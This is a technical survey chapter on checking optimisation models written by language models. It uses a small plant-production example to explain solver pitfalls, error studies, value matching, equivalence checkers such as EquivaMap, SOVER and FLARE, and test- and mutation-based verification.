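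Code can depart from correct formulas without any visible error. *DualSchool* (2025) found an example in dual models written by language models. Gurobi's Python library gives every new variable a lower limit of zero unless the programmer sets another. The language models sometimes left this default in place for a variable that must be zero or negative, which fixed it at zero. In a plant model, the same mistake could affect a variable for the daily change in bracket stock. The change is negative on days when the plant sells from stock, so the model could never plan such a day.

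Loops cause similar errors. If the code adds up machining hours over a list that contains only housings, the result is the second row of the constraint table. Other errors occur after the solver has finished. Li and colleagues mention programs that re-solve a plan every week but then print last week's result, and programs that change signs to turn a maximisation into a minimisation but don't change them back in the report.

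### Symptoms a user can notice

An answer can be too good to be possible. A housing earns $60 per machining hour and a bracket $90, so ten machining hours can't earn more than $900. This limit rules out the $960 plan but not the $870 and $840 plans. Adding up the hours each plan needs catches all three. An answer that is too low is harder to notice, because the plan is feasible. But if the plant already runs (2, 6) and the solver reports a maximum of $750, the model must be wrong, since the true maximum can't be lower than the profit the plant already makes. In a model that minimises cost, a plan that does nothing usually means that the demand constraint is missing. None of these signs appears when the omitted constraint is slack, so the user has to change the data and solve again to expose it.

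**Unbounded models.** When a housing earns $140 and a bracket $60, the best plan is (5, 0), worth $700. Suppose the language model omits y ≥ 0. The solver can then add one housing and subtract two brackets, which leaves the machining hours unchanged, frees an inspection hour and gains $20, and it can repeat this step without limit. With the usual profits of $120 and $90, the same step loses $60 and the omission has no effect. A model with this error may therefore run correctly for months, then become unbounded when prices change.

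Many solvers can report the repeating step, which modellers call an unbounded ray. Here the ray is "one more housing, two fewer brackets". It points to the missing limit because the number of brackets falls without end. A simpler method is to give every variable a huge limit, such as a million, and see which variables reach it. Some solvers stop with the message "infeasible or unbounded". Solving again with a zero objective shows which it is, since a model with nothing to maximise cannot be unbounded.

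**Infeasible models.** Suppose the language model records a housing's machining time in minutes and everything else in hours, so that the machining limit becomes 120x + y ≤ 10. The solver then reports that the optimisation model is infeasible, but not why. An irreducible infeasible set helps to diagnose the error. It is a small set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is removed. Gurobi and several other solvers can compute one.

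One way to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints in an infeasible model is to remove the constraints one at a time. A constraint stays out if the model is still infeasible without it, and goes back in if the model becomes feasible.

1. Without the inspection limit, the model is still infeasible, so the limit stays out.
2. Without the machining limit, (1, 0) is allowed, so the limit goes back.
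3. Without the contract, (0, 0) is allowed, so the contract goes back.
4. Without y ≥ 0, the model allows one housing and minus 110 brackets, so y ≥ 0 goes back.

The remaining three constraints can't all hold, because one housing needs 120 "hours", the plant has ten, and it can't make a negative number of brackets to compensate. In a linear program with n variables, a conflicting set that can't be reduced further has at most n + 1 constraints, counting the limits on variables. The method can therefore reduce thousands of constraints to a handful that a person can read, though it doesn't always find the smallest such set. A large model may also contain several conflicts, so fixing one can reveal the next.

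The set doesn't show which member is wrong. Here it is the machining limit, but the same kind of conflict would arise if the customer really had ordered six housings a day, in which case the model would be correct and the order impossible. If the language model responds to the minutes error by deleting the contract, the solver returns no housings and eight brackets (in whole units), worth $720, and no longer reports a conflict even though the error remains.

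Zhou and colleagues found that a language model was better at repairing visible failures than hidden ones. They let it reconsider its work three times on the IndustryOR benchmark. It corrected 66.7% of the programs that had crashed or proved infeasible, but only 21.4% of those that had run and solved the wrong problem. There were also more programs of the second kind.

### Which errors are common

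Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, compared language models' formulations with a reference part by part. They used four problems: packing a knapsack, assigning aircraft to routes, finding the cheapest adequate diet and scheduling aircraft landings. GPT-5 and two much smaller models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, formulated each problem with six different prompts. For each of the 72 attempts, they measured recall (the share of the reference constraints that the model included) and precision (the share of the model's constraints that were in the reference). They also measured recall and precision for variables, and compared the optimal values.

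GPT-5 matched the optimal value in all 24 of its attempts, but five formulations lacked constraints. With a prompt that laid out the reasoning like a program, it wrote only 40% of the diet problem's constraints and still got the right cost. Across the three language models, all 18 diet formulations had the right optimal value, but six were incomplete. On the landing problem, GPT-5 included every constraint with only two of the prompts, one that asked it to write three formulations and choose the best, and another that asked for the variables, objective and constraints in separate steps. LLaMA's optimal values on that problem were wrong by at least 85% in every case where the study gives a figure.

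Refai and Ahmed conclude that complete and numerically accurate constraints matter most for the solver's result, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report a correlation of 0.92 between errors in the constraints' numbers and errors in the optimal value, but most of it probably comes from a single LLaMA formulation whose optimal value was off by 160 times the correct one. In two attempts at the landing problem, DeepSeek Math scored perfectly on constraints but found only a quarter of the variables and missed the optimal value by 75% or more. The precision scores also penalise harmless additions. In four attempts at the knapsack problem, LLaMA lost a third of its score for stating that quantities cannot be negative.

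Other studies also find that constraints are the weak point, but they differ on what goes wrong with them. *SemOPT* still failed on 40 problems after its search for better formulations. Zhou and colleagues traced 28 of these failures to the formulas, including 15 to constraints, and only three to code. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of errors on the NL4Opt word problems to missing constraints, and 20.0% on a harder collection. In logistics problems, however, *ORThought* (2025) found that language models more often wrote a required element incorrectly than left it out or invented one. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task, with incorrect constraints making up 15.5% of errors and missing ones 8.5%. The difference matters for detection because a missing constraint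 can only make the answer look better, while an incorrect one can move it in either direction.

Li and colleagues report the largest count of errors. They gave 484 benchmark problems to thirteen language models, and specialists in operations research judged all 6,292 results. About a third (2,084) contained an error, and 580 of those still had the correct optimal value. Among results with the correct value, the share that contained an error ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM.

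In this count, errors in variables were the most common (1,126 results), followed by errors in code (675), constraints (571) and objectives (92). The ranking depends heavily on which models and problems were included. One very small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 code errors. Constraint errors outnumbered variable errors for three of the four specially trained models, but for none of the general ones. Most of the problems were also simple, so they had fewer constraints to get wrong. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these models made too few errors on such problems to justify labelling their results.

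### Specialist reviewers

Li and colleagues built a checking system, also called OptArgus, on their 83 types. It reads the description, the formulas and the code together. A coordinating agent first separates firm rules from preferences and notes the quantities and units, then calls on up to four specialist reviewers, one for each family of errors. The reviewers are all the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions. Each returns the suspect element, the type of error and the evidence, and the coordinator can have another reviewer check a finding. A fixed set of rules then merges duplicates, drops findings that follow from another error and ranks the rest, and the system is allowed to report no errors.

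Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single reviewer, which was one request to the same language model with the same list of error types. The single reviewer raised false alarms on 51.7% of the 484 correct reference models, and OptArgus on 14.7%. The researchers also planted one error in each of 1,266 models. OptArgus put the right error family first in 76.7% of these and the exact type in 40.3%, compared with 72.3% and 33.9% for the single reviewer. They couldn't plant 25 of the 83 types in any of the problems, so the test doesn't show whether OptArgus can find those.

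For the 6,292 real results, the study gives F1 scores, which reach 1 only when a reviewer flags every error and nothing else.

| Errors in | Results affected | F1, single reviewer | F1, OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Code | 675 | 0.294 | 0.431 |
| Constraints | 571 | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Objective | 92 | 0.404 | 0.541 |
| Any family | 2,084 | 0.521 | 0.617 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the detailed instructions, which warn each reviewer about typical mistakes, such as insisting on whole numbers in a blending problem. When Li and colleagues removed these instructions but kept the four reviewers, the share of planted errors whose exact type was ranked first fell from 40.3% to 22.8%, below the single reviewer's score. The gain also depends on the underlying language model. With Qwen3-Max-Preview instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, OptArgus and the single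 reviewer named the exact type equally often, and OptArgus's false-alarm rate rose to 27.3%.

False alarms matter more as language models write better formulations. Kimi-K2.5, the most accurate of the thirteen, made errors in about 15 of every 100 formulations. If the 14.7% false-alarm rate held for the 85 correct ones, OptArgus would raise twelve or thirteen false alarms, nearly as many as the real errors.

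## Comparing a generated model with a trusted one

A reviewer has to judge a generated model from the description alone, but if a trusted model of the same problem exists, a program can compare the two models. Most benchmarks work this way. The usual method, value matching, compares only the optimal values. Li and Hai, for example, allow a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. Where the recorded answer is "No Best Solution", they accept any model that is infeasible or unbounded.

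### Matching the optimal value

Value matching can accept a wrong model. In the earlier example, leaving out the plant's inspection limit changes the optimal value when a housing earns $120 and a bracket $90, but not when they earn $140 and $60. If both profits are positive, the optimal value is wrong exactly when a bracket earns more than half as much as a housing. Whether value matching detects the missing limit therefore depends on the profits, which have nothing to do with inspection. In Li and Hai's experiments, about a quarter of the models with one planted error still gave the right optimal value.

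Value matching also rejects correct models. It rejects the plant model in another currency, and one that subtracts a fixed rent of $200 a day and so gives $580 for the same best plan. Differences over whether quantities must be whole numbers cause more mismatches. Li and Hai took 207 test problems from the NL4Opt contest and solved each one's official annotation, which lists its objective and constraints, once allowing fractions and once requiring whole numbers. The published value matched at least one of the two solutions for 189 problems, but for 71 of these it matched only the whole-number solution. A generated model that allows fractions fails on all 71, even if the text doesn't make clear whether half a unit makes sense.

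As *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* points out, value matching is uninformative when the reference model is infeasible, because a generated model can be infeasible for a different reason. It can also be slow on hard MILPs, since the solver may need hours to find the optimal value.

An obvious improvement is to solve both models on several data sets and compare their optimal values. If two linear programs with the same objective formula have the same optimal value for every possible set of profits, they allow the same plans. Suppose instead that one model allows a plan that the other forbids. That plan breaks one of the second model's constraints. If the profits are chosen so that the objective equals the left side of that constraint, the first model has a higher optimal value. For example, the missing inspection limit is x + y ≤ 8, so a profit of $1 for each product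 gives an optimal value of 8 in the correct model and 9 in the faulty one.

With whole-number variables, two models can have the same optimal value for every set of profits and still allow different plans. For example, a faulty rule that forbids only the plan (2, 3) never changes the optimal value, because (2, 3) lies halfway between (1, 3) and (3, 3), and one of those always earns at least as much. Nobody can try every set of profits either, so in practice comparing optimal values can find errors but can't prove there are none.

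### Errors in the recorded answers

The comparison is reliable only if the recorded answer is correct. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* reports a "surprisingly high error rate" in the common benchmarks. It also cleans the data sets and scores the systems again on the cleaned versions. Li and Hai mention another group that had to review and correct the NL4Opt and IndustryOR answers before using them.

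Li and Hai also checked NL4Opt's official records against each other. For 18 of the 207 problems, or 8.7%, the published answer matched neither solution of the annotation. The differences are often large:

| Annotation, fractions allowed | Annotation, whole numbers only | Published answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,625 | 5,625 | 7,500 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 648 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 65,000 |
| 3,200 | 3,200 | −100,000 |

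The value −100,000 appears four times in the published answers. It looks like a code for "no solution" rather than an optimal value, yet all four problems, as annotated, have a finite optimum when fractions are allowed.

The check was mechanical, and nobody reread the 18 texts to decide which record was wrong. In a few cases both records could be right, if the intended model requires whole numbers for only some variables. Li and Hai list 38 more suspect cases across four benchmarks, where six of eight generated models agreed on a value that differed from the published one. They count none of these as confirmed.

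If 8.7% of the published answers were wrong, a perfect language model would score about 91%, and a system that made the same mistakes as the answer key would score higher than it deserved. Li and Hai gave DeepSeek-V4-flash eight attempts at each NL4Opt problem, and at least one attempt matched the published answer for 87.7% of the problems. Errors in the benchmark probably explain some of the remaining failures. Several groups also train language models with rewards that depend on what the solver returns, so a wrong published answer can reward an incorrect optimisation model.

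### Matching the variables

A stronger comparison looks at the models themselves, but two correct models may not have the same variables. Here is another way to write the plant model. It uses the number of housings, x, and the total number of units, t:

```
maximise    90t + 30x
subject to    t       ≤  8     (inspection hours)
              t +  x  ≤ 10     (machining hours)
                   x  ≥  1     (contract)
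              t −  x  ≥  0     (brackets not negative)
```

The number of brackets is t − x. The best plan is t = 8 and x = 2, worth $780, which is the familiar plan of two housings and six brackets.

One method compares the structure of the models. ORGEval, the system in *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, represents each model as a network, with one node for each variable and one for each constraint. A line joins each variable to every constraint in which it appears and is labelled with the coefficient. The program gives each node a "colour" based on its numbers, such as a profit or a limit, and then repeatedly updates the colour according to the node's neighbours. If the two networks end up with different colours, the models differ in more than the names and order of their variables and constraints. Equal colours don't always prove that the models match, because some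 symmetrical networks get the same colours even though they are different. The paper gives a condition, which a program can check, under which equal colours do prove a match.

ORGEval is much faster than solving the models, but it rejects correct models that are written differently from the reference model. It would reject the version of the plant with t and x, because its coefficients differ from the reference model's. Zhu and Xu ran their own implementation of this method and found 51 pairs of models that it rejected even though the two models in each pair provably allowed the same plans. The best language model scored 54.82% on ORGEval's own benchmark, Bench4Opt, but that figure may be too low because ORGEval rejects some correct models.

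*EquivaMap* (2025) gives a language model the variables and constraints of both models and asks it to write each variable of the reference model as a linear formula in the generated model's variables. For the plant, these formulas are x = x and y = t − x. A program then solves the generated model, translates its best plan and checks that the result is feasible and optimal in the reference model. The plan t = 8, x = 2 becomes x = 2, y = 6, which passes. A change of currency doesn't affect the result, because the program evaluates the translated plan with the reference model's objective.

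To test the method, the researchers altered textbook problems in known ways to make a set of model pairs called EquivaFormulation. *EquivaMap* reports that its method was right on every type of pair. Value matching scored 0% on pairs with a rescaled objective. It also scored 0% on pairs in which the second model was an unrelated problem of finding any feasible plan, because it accepted all of them as equivalent.

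EquivaMap still checks only one plan on one data set. If the generated model omits the plant's contract, its best plan is (2, 6), which is also the reference model's best plan, so the faulty model passes. The method also depends on the language model's formulas, which were less reliable in later tests. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran the released code with several leading language models and got 1,935 of 2,178 pairs right (88.84%). Most of the errors came from formulas that were inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous. Linear formulas also can't express every relationship between variables. For example, the reference model may have a yes-or-no variable for whether a machine is in use, while the generated model has only the machine's hours. The first is 1 whenever the second is above zero, and no linear formula can express that.

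### Searching for a plan that separates the models

SOVER, the system of Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, doesn't need the best plan at all. It relies on an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). This kind of program takes a statement about unknown numbers and either finds numbers that make it true or proves that none exist. A language model first matches the variables of the two models, and SOVER rewrites the generated model in the reference model's variables. It then puts two questions to an SMT solver called Z3:

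1. Is there a plan that one model allows and the other forbids?
2. Are there two allowed plans that the models rank differently?

If Z3 proves that the answer to both questions is no, the models allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. In the version of the plant model that uses t and x, SOVER would replace t with x + y. The four constraints then become those of the original model, and the objective, 90(x + y) + 30x, simplifies to 120x + 90y.

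If the models differ, Z3 returns an example. For the model without the inspection limit, the answer to the first question could be (1, 8). For the model without the contract, it could be (0, 8), even though both models have the same best plan. If the language model swapped the two profits, the allowed plans would be the same, so Z3 would find no example for the first question. For the second, it would find a pair such as (1, 7) and (2, 6), whose profits are $750 and $780 in the reference model but $930 and $900 in the faulty one. A person can check such an example by hand, which makes it far more useful than a verdict of "not equivalent".

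The table shows how many pairs each of three methods judged correctly in Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's tests on EquivaFormulation. The graph comparison is the colouring procedure without ORGEval's extra condition.

| Change to the reference model | Still the same problem? | Pairs | Graph comparison | EquivaMap | SOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names changed | Yes | 243 | 243 | 234 | 243 |
| Variables replaced by linear formulas | Yes | 243 | 51 | 186 | 243 |
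| Objective rescaled | Yes | 243 | 243 | 166 | 242 |
| Objective moved into a constraint | Yes | 243 | 0 | 233 | 243 |
| Constraints removed that weren't binding | No | 243 | 243 | 197 | 241 |
| All nine kinds of change | | 2,178 | 1,369 | 1,935 | 2,173 |

EquivaMap's 197 in the fifth row is surprisingly high, because removing such constraints often leaves the best plan unchanged. A pair also fails if the language model can't find usable formulas, so some of these verdicts may be correct only because it found none.

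SOVER took about seven seconds per pair, nearly all of it for the language model, while Z3 needed 0.03 seconds. For smooth nonlinear models, such as one that chooses the radius of a water tank instead of its volume, SOVER replaces Z3 with dReal, a solver that works to a small numerical tolerance. SOVER was right on 149 of 150 such pairs, and the one failure came from an incomplete match between the variables. It also got 111 of 116 right on FormulationBench, a harder set built by Robbins and colleagues.

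Variable matching is SOVER's weak point, because Z3 proves only that the models agree under the match it was given. After a first attempt, SOVER prompts the language model to correct its match, telling it that the earlier one was mathematically invalid and must not be repeated. This could replace a correct match with a wrong one. The proof also covers only one problem size, because SOVER writes out a model with many products or cities for a small, fixed number of them. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal warn that the solver's work can grow exponentially on industrial models with thousands of whole-number variables and constraints.

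### Certificates that anyone can check

With SOVER, the user has to trust that Z3 searched correctly. Zhu and Xu designed ModelEquivBench so that each verdict comes with evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. For linear programs, the evidence is a list of multipliers like the one that proved no plan earns more than $780.

Suppose the generated plant model has a constraint, y ≤ 7, that the reference model lacks. The reference model's inspection limit is x + y ≤ 8, and its contract can be written as −x ≤ −1. Adding these gives y ≤ 7, so the extra constraint excludes nothing. To prove that two models allow the same plans, the program must derive every constraint of each model from the constraints of the other in this way. If a constraint doesn't follow, the evidence is a plan that breaks it but satisfies the other model, such as (1, 8) when the inspection limit is missing. ModelEquivBench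 uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

ModelEquivBench answers seven questions separately:

- Does the code build a usable model?
- Is there a way to match the variables?
- Do the models allow the same plans?
- Do they allow the same plans once helper variables are ignored?
- Do they rank plans in the same order?
- Do they have the same optimal value?
- Do they have the same best plans?

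Any of these questions can remain unanswered, and ModelEquivBench then records the reason, such as a time limit or a type of model it can't handle.

In Zhu and Xu's test on problems from Bench4Opt, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B together produced 686 usable models. ModelEquivBench matched the variables of 571 with those of the trusted models. It could determine whether the allowed plans were the same for only 246 of those, and found that 233 were the same and 13 were different. It reached its two-minute limit on at least one question for 144 pairs, and it never resolved the question about helper variables.

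ModelEquivBench proves few differences partly because it labels two models "different" only after ruling out every possible match. One failed match isn't enough, because another might work. ModelEquivBench can rule out every match only for models with at most seven variables and no yes-or-no variables.

These results make value matching look better than the earlier examples did. Of the 109 usable models that ModelEquivBench proved different from the reference, 95 had a different optimal value, so value matching would have rejected them too. Zhu and Xu report no "strict" false acceptance by value matching, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because their method left more than half of the comparisons of allowed plans unsettled.

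Trying every match can hide mislabelled variables. Suppose the language model swaps the two products throughout, so that the variable labelled "housings" has the brackets' profit and machining time, and the variable labelled "brackets" has the housings'. ModelEquivBench can match each variable with the opposite one and prove that the two models are the same. The optimal value, $780, is also right. But the report to the plant manager would list six housings and two brackets, which need fourteen machining hours. A comparison should therefore match variables by meaning wherever the labels are clear.

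### Proof for all data

Zhu and Xu's certificates cover only one data set. FLARE, a system by Robbins and colleagues, tries to prove that two models agree for all data and all problem sizes. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

A coding agent, Claude Code, first translates both models into Lean, along with a rule for converting one model's data into the other's. It then looks for formulas that translate plans in both directions, as Robbins and colleagues' definition requires, and writes a proof that the formulas always work. FLARE accepts the result only if Lean confirms the proof and the proof skips no steps and adds no assumptions.

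The version of the plant with t and x shows why a proof for all data is a stricter test than value matching. It limits the total number of units to the number of inspection hours, which is right only because every unit needs one hour. A proof for all data would fail, since a housing might need two hours. The proof succeeds if the list of assumptions says that each unit always needs one hour. Someone therefore has to decide which facts are permanent and which may change, a decision that value matching doesn't require.

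Robbins and colleagues built FormulationBench from 20 problems and 109 formulations, including cuts and other reformulations that earlier AI systems had proposed. Their main test used 54 pairs of formulations from 16 problems that are hard to solve. The second formulation was a valid rewriting of the first in 42 pairs and an invalid one in the other 12. FLARE-NL, in the last row, is a cheaper version that gives a language model the same definition of a valid rewriting and asks for a verdict but no proof.

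| Method | Valid pairs accepted (of 42) | Invalid pairs rejected (of 12) | Accuracy | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 40 | 5 | 83.3% | 2.1 seconds | not given |
| EquivaMap | 37 | 7 | 81.5% | 6.1 seconds | $0.026 |
| FLARE | 42 | 12 | 100% | 6.8 minutes | $1.18 |
| FLARE-NL | 42 | 12 | 100% | 13.9 seconds | $0.048 |

The accuracy column overstates how well value matching works, because a program that accepted every pair would score 77.8%. Value matching accepted seven of the twelve invalid pairs, including all three with an invalid cut, because those cuts did not change the optimal value on the test data. EquivaMap also accepted these three pairs, and it rejected all five valid pairs that needed a nonlinear formula. While preparing the benchmark, Robbins and colleagues also found four reformulations from another research group that were wrong or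 relied on unstated assumptions.

FLARE can prove that a model is valid but not that one is invalid, the reverse of SOVER. If it finds no proof, either the models differ or the agent stopped before finding one. With Claude Opus 5 it found all 42 proofs, the most expensive of which cost $8.02. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy fell to 79.6% because the agent failed to prove some valid pairs. A user who wants a definite answer could therefore search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if the search finds none.

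A proof in Lean also does not help if the translation into Lean is wrong. A doctoral student in operations research read all 109 translations in the benchmark line by line and found no errors, but the formulations came from academic benchmarks and were much smaller than a typical industrial model. Robbins and colleagues suggest replacing the language model at this stage with an ordinary program that translates from a standard modelling language, which would remove the risk.

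FLARE-NL was right on every pair in three runs with Opus 5, which raises the question of whether the proofs are worth the money. It was right on about 95% or more with GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But its accuracy depended on the list of assumptions. When the researchers removed the unstated assumptions from the prompt and let the language model add reasonable ones, accuracy fell to 93.2% for Opus 5 and 75.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Robbins and colleagues recommend FLARE-NL for quick screening, and FLARE where an error would be unacceptable, as in running a power grid.

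### When there is a model to compare with

All these methods need a trusted model, so they can't show whether the first model of a new problem is right. They also can't correct errors in the trusted model, so a generated model that is provably equivalent to a faulty reference has the same fault.

A trusted model exists in some common situations. One is **reformulation**, where a company has a correct model that takes too long to solve and asks a language model for a faster version. Both models should describe exactly the same problem, and the proofs apply directly. A rejection still needs review, because the strict definition can also reject a deliberate shortcut. Moving a model from one solver's language to another is a similar but easier task, because the variables usually keep their names.

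Another case is **revision of an approved model**, where the two models are meant to differ, so a plain comparison would always fail. But a modeller can often undo the intended change and compare the rest. Suppose the plant adds a rule that it must make at least as many brackets as housings, and the language model loses the contract while rewriting the whole model. Both models return (2, 6) and $780, so value matching doesn't detect the error. Deleting the new rule from the revised model should make the two equivalent, but an SMT solver finds that the revised model allows (0, 8), which the approved model rules out.

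The same approach works for larger changes if the new model contains the old one as a special case. For example, a weekly model of the plant should be equivalent to the daily one when the week has a single day. This check confirms that the new model still includes the old rules, which is valuable because a language model can easily drop one when it rewrites a long program. It doesn't test the new parts, such as how stock passes from one day to the next.

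The third case is **benchmarks**, for which researchers developed most of these methods. Stronger comparisons would remove many of the wrong scores that value matching gives, but they require a full reference model for each problem, not just a number. Their counterexamples could also help to find errors in the benchmarks. If two models give 5,625 and 7,500, the difference doesn't show which is wrong, but a reader can check a plan that only one model allows against the problem text.

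Comparing two models can also be useful when neither is trusted. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* describes a system that explores many possible models of one problem and discards those that are trivially equivalent to others. If two of the remaining models differ, you can ask the plant manager whether a plan that only one of them allows is possible. "Could you make one housing and eight brackets in a day?" is much easier to answer than whether a set of formulas is correct.

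## Tests written from the problem description

Comparisons like these need a second model. Modellers usually write a simple model from the specification first, then refine it into faster, more complicated versions. *On Testing Constraint Programs* (2010) describes CPTEST, an early tool that tested the later versions against the first. This method assumes that most faults arise during the refinement. When a language model writes the first model too, only the description is left to test against.

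Programmers test a program by choosing an input, working out from the specification what the program should do with it, and comparing that with what the program does. An optimisation model can be tested the same way. The input can be a set of data whose best plan is known, or a single plan that the model should either allow or forbid.

Such tests work best when they refer to business quantities, such as the numbers of housings and brackets, because a test that refers to x and y can't run on the version of the plant model that uses x and t, although that model is correct. A few lines of code can translate each model's variables into those quantities, so the same test can run on any model. If the test also calculates the profit itself, from the plan and the figures in the description, a correct model in another currency passes too.

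### Three tests for the plant

The tester has to be sure of the expected result without using a solver. This is easy if the case is extreme or the test checks only one plan.

1. With two machining hours a day instead of ten, the best plan is one housing and no brackets. The contract requires a housing, and that housing uses both hours.
2. The model must allow three housings and four brackets, which need seven inspection hours and ten machining hours.
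3. The model must forbid one housing and eight brackets, which need nine inspection hours.

For the second and third tests, the tester fixes both quantities and uses the solver to check whether the model is still feasible. The table shows the results for six faulty models.

| Error in the model | Test 1: two machining hours | Test 2: allow (3, 4) | Test 3: forbid (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit left out | Pass | Pass | Fail |
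| Machining limit left out | Fail, returns (8, 0) | Pass | Pass |
| Contract left out | Fail, returns (0, 2) | Pass | Pass |
| "At least one" turned into "exactly one" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Seven inspection hours instead of eight | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The two profits swapped | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first three tests don't catch the last two errors. Test 1 can't expose the swapped profits because it has only one feasible plan, so the objective doesn't affect which plan the model returns. A fourth test, with 100 machining hours, catches both errors. Only inspection limits production in this test, and a housing earns more than a bracket, so the best plan is eight housings. The model with seven inspection hours returns seven housings, and the one with swapped profits returns one housing and seven brackets.

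Working out the best plan by hand soon becomes impossible as problems grow. With fifty products and twenty machines, few people could work it out even for an extreme case. Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriSimpl* that writing reliable tests for an optimisation model is a hard optimisation problem. Tests of a single plan are easier to write for large problems, because the tester only has to add up the hours.

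### The IBM framework

Zadorojniy and colleagues, who work at IBM, gave the whole procedure to four language-model agents.

1. The first reads the description and writes an interface, which lists the inputs and sets the form in which any model must return its plan.
2. The second writes tests from the description and the interface.
3. The third writes an auxiliary model from the description, the interface and the tests. The system runs the tests on this model to find out whether the tests themselves make sense.
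4. The fourth makes a mutant, a copy of the auxiliary model with one error put in on purpose, such as x + y ≤ 7 in place of x + y ≤ 8. The system runs the tests again, and at least one of them should now fail.

If the auxiliary model fails a test, the system keeps the interface, discards the rest and starts again, until a model passes or the attempts run out. The system doesn't give the agents the reason the last attempt failed, because this information hadn't helped in the researchers' experiments.

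The mutants guard against tests that are too easy, since a suite that accepts every model will also accept the auxiliary one. A suite's mutation coverage is the share of mutants it catches. The first three plant tests miss the mutant with seven inspection hours, but the fourth catches it. Full coverage isn't always possible, because some mutants behave the same as the original model. For example, if a model contains the redundant limit y ≤ 8, raising it to 9 changes nothing that a test could detect. High coverage means little unless the original model passes, because one mistaken test can make every model fail, including the mutants.

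Zadorojniy and colleagues drew 100 problems from NLP4LP, a collection based largely on textbooks and lecture notes, and excluded three whose descriptions were ambiguous. When OpenAI's o1-preview was used for all four roles, the tests caught 76% of the mutants. When the weaker GPT-4o wrote the auxiliary models, they caught 69%. Each figure comes from about 200 mutants. By the paper's formula for the margin of error, √(ln(2/δ)/2M) with M mutants and δ = 0.05, either figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the problems needed 3.5 attempts or fewer on average, and the worst needed 8.5.

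The researchers judged 87 of the 97 auxiliary models correct, partly by value matching and partly by reading the disputed models. The system normally stops only when a model has passed its tests, so most of the ten wrong models probably passed theirs.

A more realistic trial used nine models from outside the process that wrote the tests, though they came from the GPT-4o version of the same system. Another agent rewrote the tests to fit the models' variable names. The researchers had picked these nine because their answers differed from the recorded ones, so value matching would have rejected them all. On inspection, seven were correct. The tests passed five of the seven and wrongly failed the other two. They also failed both incorrect models, one because of a reversed inequality and the other because it allowed fractions where the problem needed whole numbers. Two incorrect models are far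 too few to estimate how often the tests would miss an error.

### How many errors the tests should catch

Zadorojniy and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance of catching a mutant. Suppose a model has m constraints, d of them are binding, and the mutant changes one constraint chosen at random. The proof makes two assumptions: the tests check that the best plan or the optimal value hasn't changed, and a change to any binding constraint makes the old best plan infeasible. The tests then catch every change to a binding constraint, so they catch the mutant with probability at least d/m. In the plant, two of the three constraints are binding, which gives two-thirds. (Counting y ≥ 0 as a fourth constraint lowers this to a half.)

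The second assumption holds only when the mutant tightens the constraint. If a mutant loosens the inspection limit to nine hours, the old plan (2, 6) is still feasible. The plant tests would catch this mutant anyway because the extra hour changes the best plan, but loosening a binding constraint doesn't always change the answer.

Suppose the plant also has storage racks for only six brackets a day. The best plan is still (2, 6), and three of the four constraints are binding, so the formula gives three-quarters. But when each constraint is loosened by one unit in turn, a test of the current answer catches only one of the four mutants. An eleventh machining hour raises the optimal value to $810, while adding a ninth inspection hour or a seventh rack, or reducing the housing contract to zero, changes neither the plan nor the value. This weakness matters because leaving out a constraint, one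 of the most common errors language models make, is the most extreme way of loosening it.

Zadorojniy and colleagues also argue that mutants with a single change are the hardest to catch, so a suite that does well on them should do at least as well on models with several errors. Their proof assumes that tests that catch a mutant will still catch it after a second error is added, which isn't always true. With nine inspection hours, the model returns (1, 8) and the tests catch it. If the contract also changes from one housing to two, the best plan is (2, 6) again, worth $780, so the second error hides the first.

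In ordinary software testing, the same idea is only a hypothesis, called the coupling effect. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) describes how testers expect tests that catch simple faults to catch a large percentage of complex ones, but not all.

Industrial models can have thousands of constraints, few of which are binding. If 50 out of 5,000 are binding, the lower bound falls to 1%. Good tests may catch far more, but a test that checks only today's answer won't, because it can't detect a missing slack constraint.

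The remedy is to write tests in which different rules determine the answer. In the plant example, the contract and the machining limit determine it when two machining hours are available, and the inspection limit determines it when a hundred are. A model with 5,000 constraints usually has far fewer kinds of rule, because one formula produces a constraint for every product, machine and day. It is therefore realistic to write at least one test for each kind.

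### When one language model writes both

A language model that writes both the tests and the optimisation model may misread the description the same way both times. If it takes "at least one housing" to mean "exactly one", the tests will check for exactly one housing and the faulty model will pass them.

The tests help more if the language model's misreadings when it writes them are independent of its misreadings when it writes the optimisation model. Suppose it misreads a sentence 30% of the time, always in the same way, and the tests expose any disagreement. If the two readings are independent, the tests and the optimisation model are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 42% of cases, and the system starts again. About 16% of the optimisation models it finally accepts (9 in 58) are wrong. If the two readings are always the same, the tests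 and the optimisation model never disagree, and 30% of the accepted models are wrong, the same as without tests.

The IBM system is between these extremes. The agent that writes the tests never sees the model, so a faulty model can't influence the tests. But the agent that writes the model sees the tests and may copy a mistake from them.

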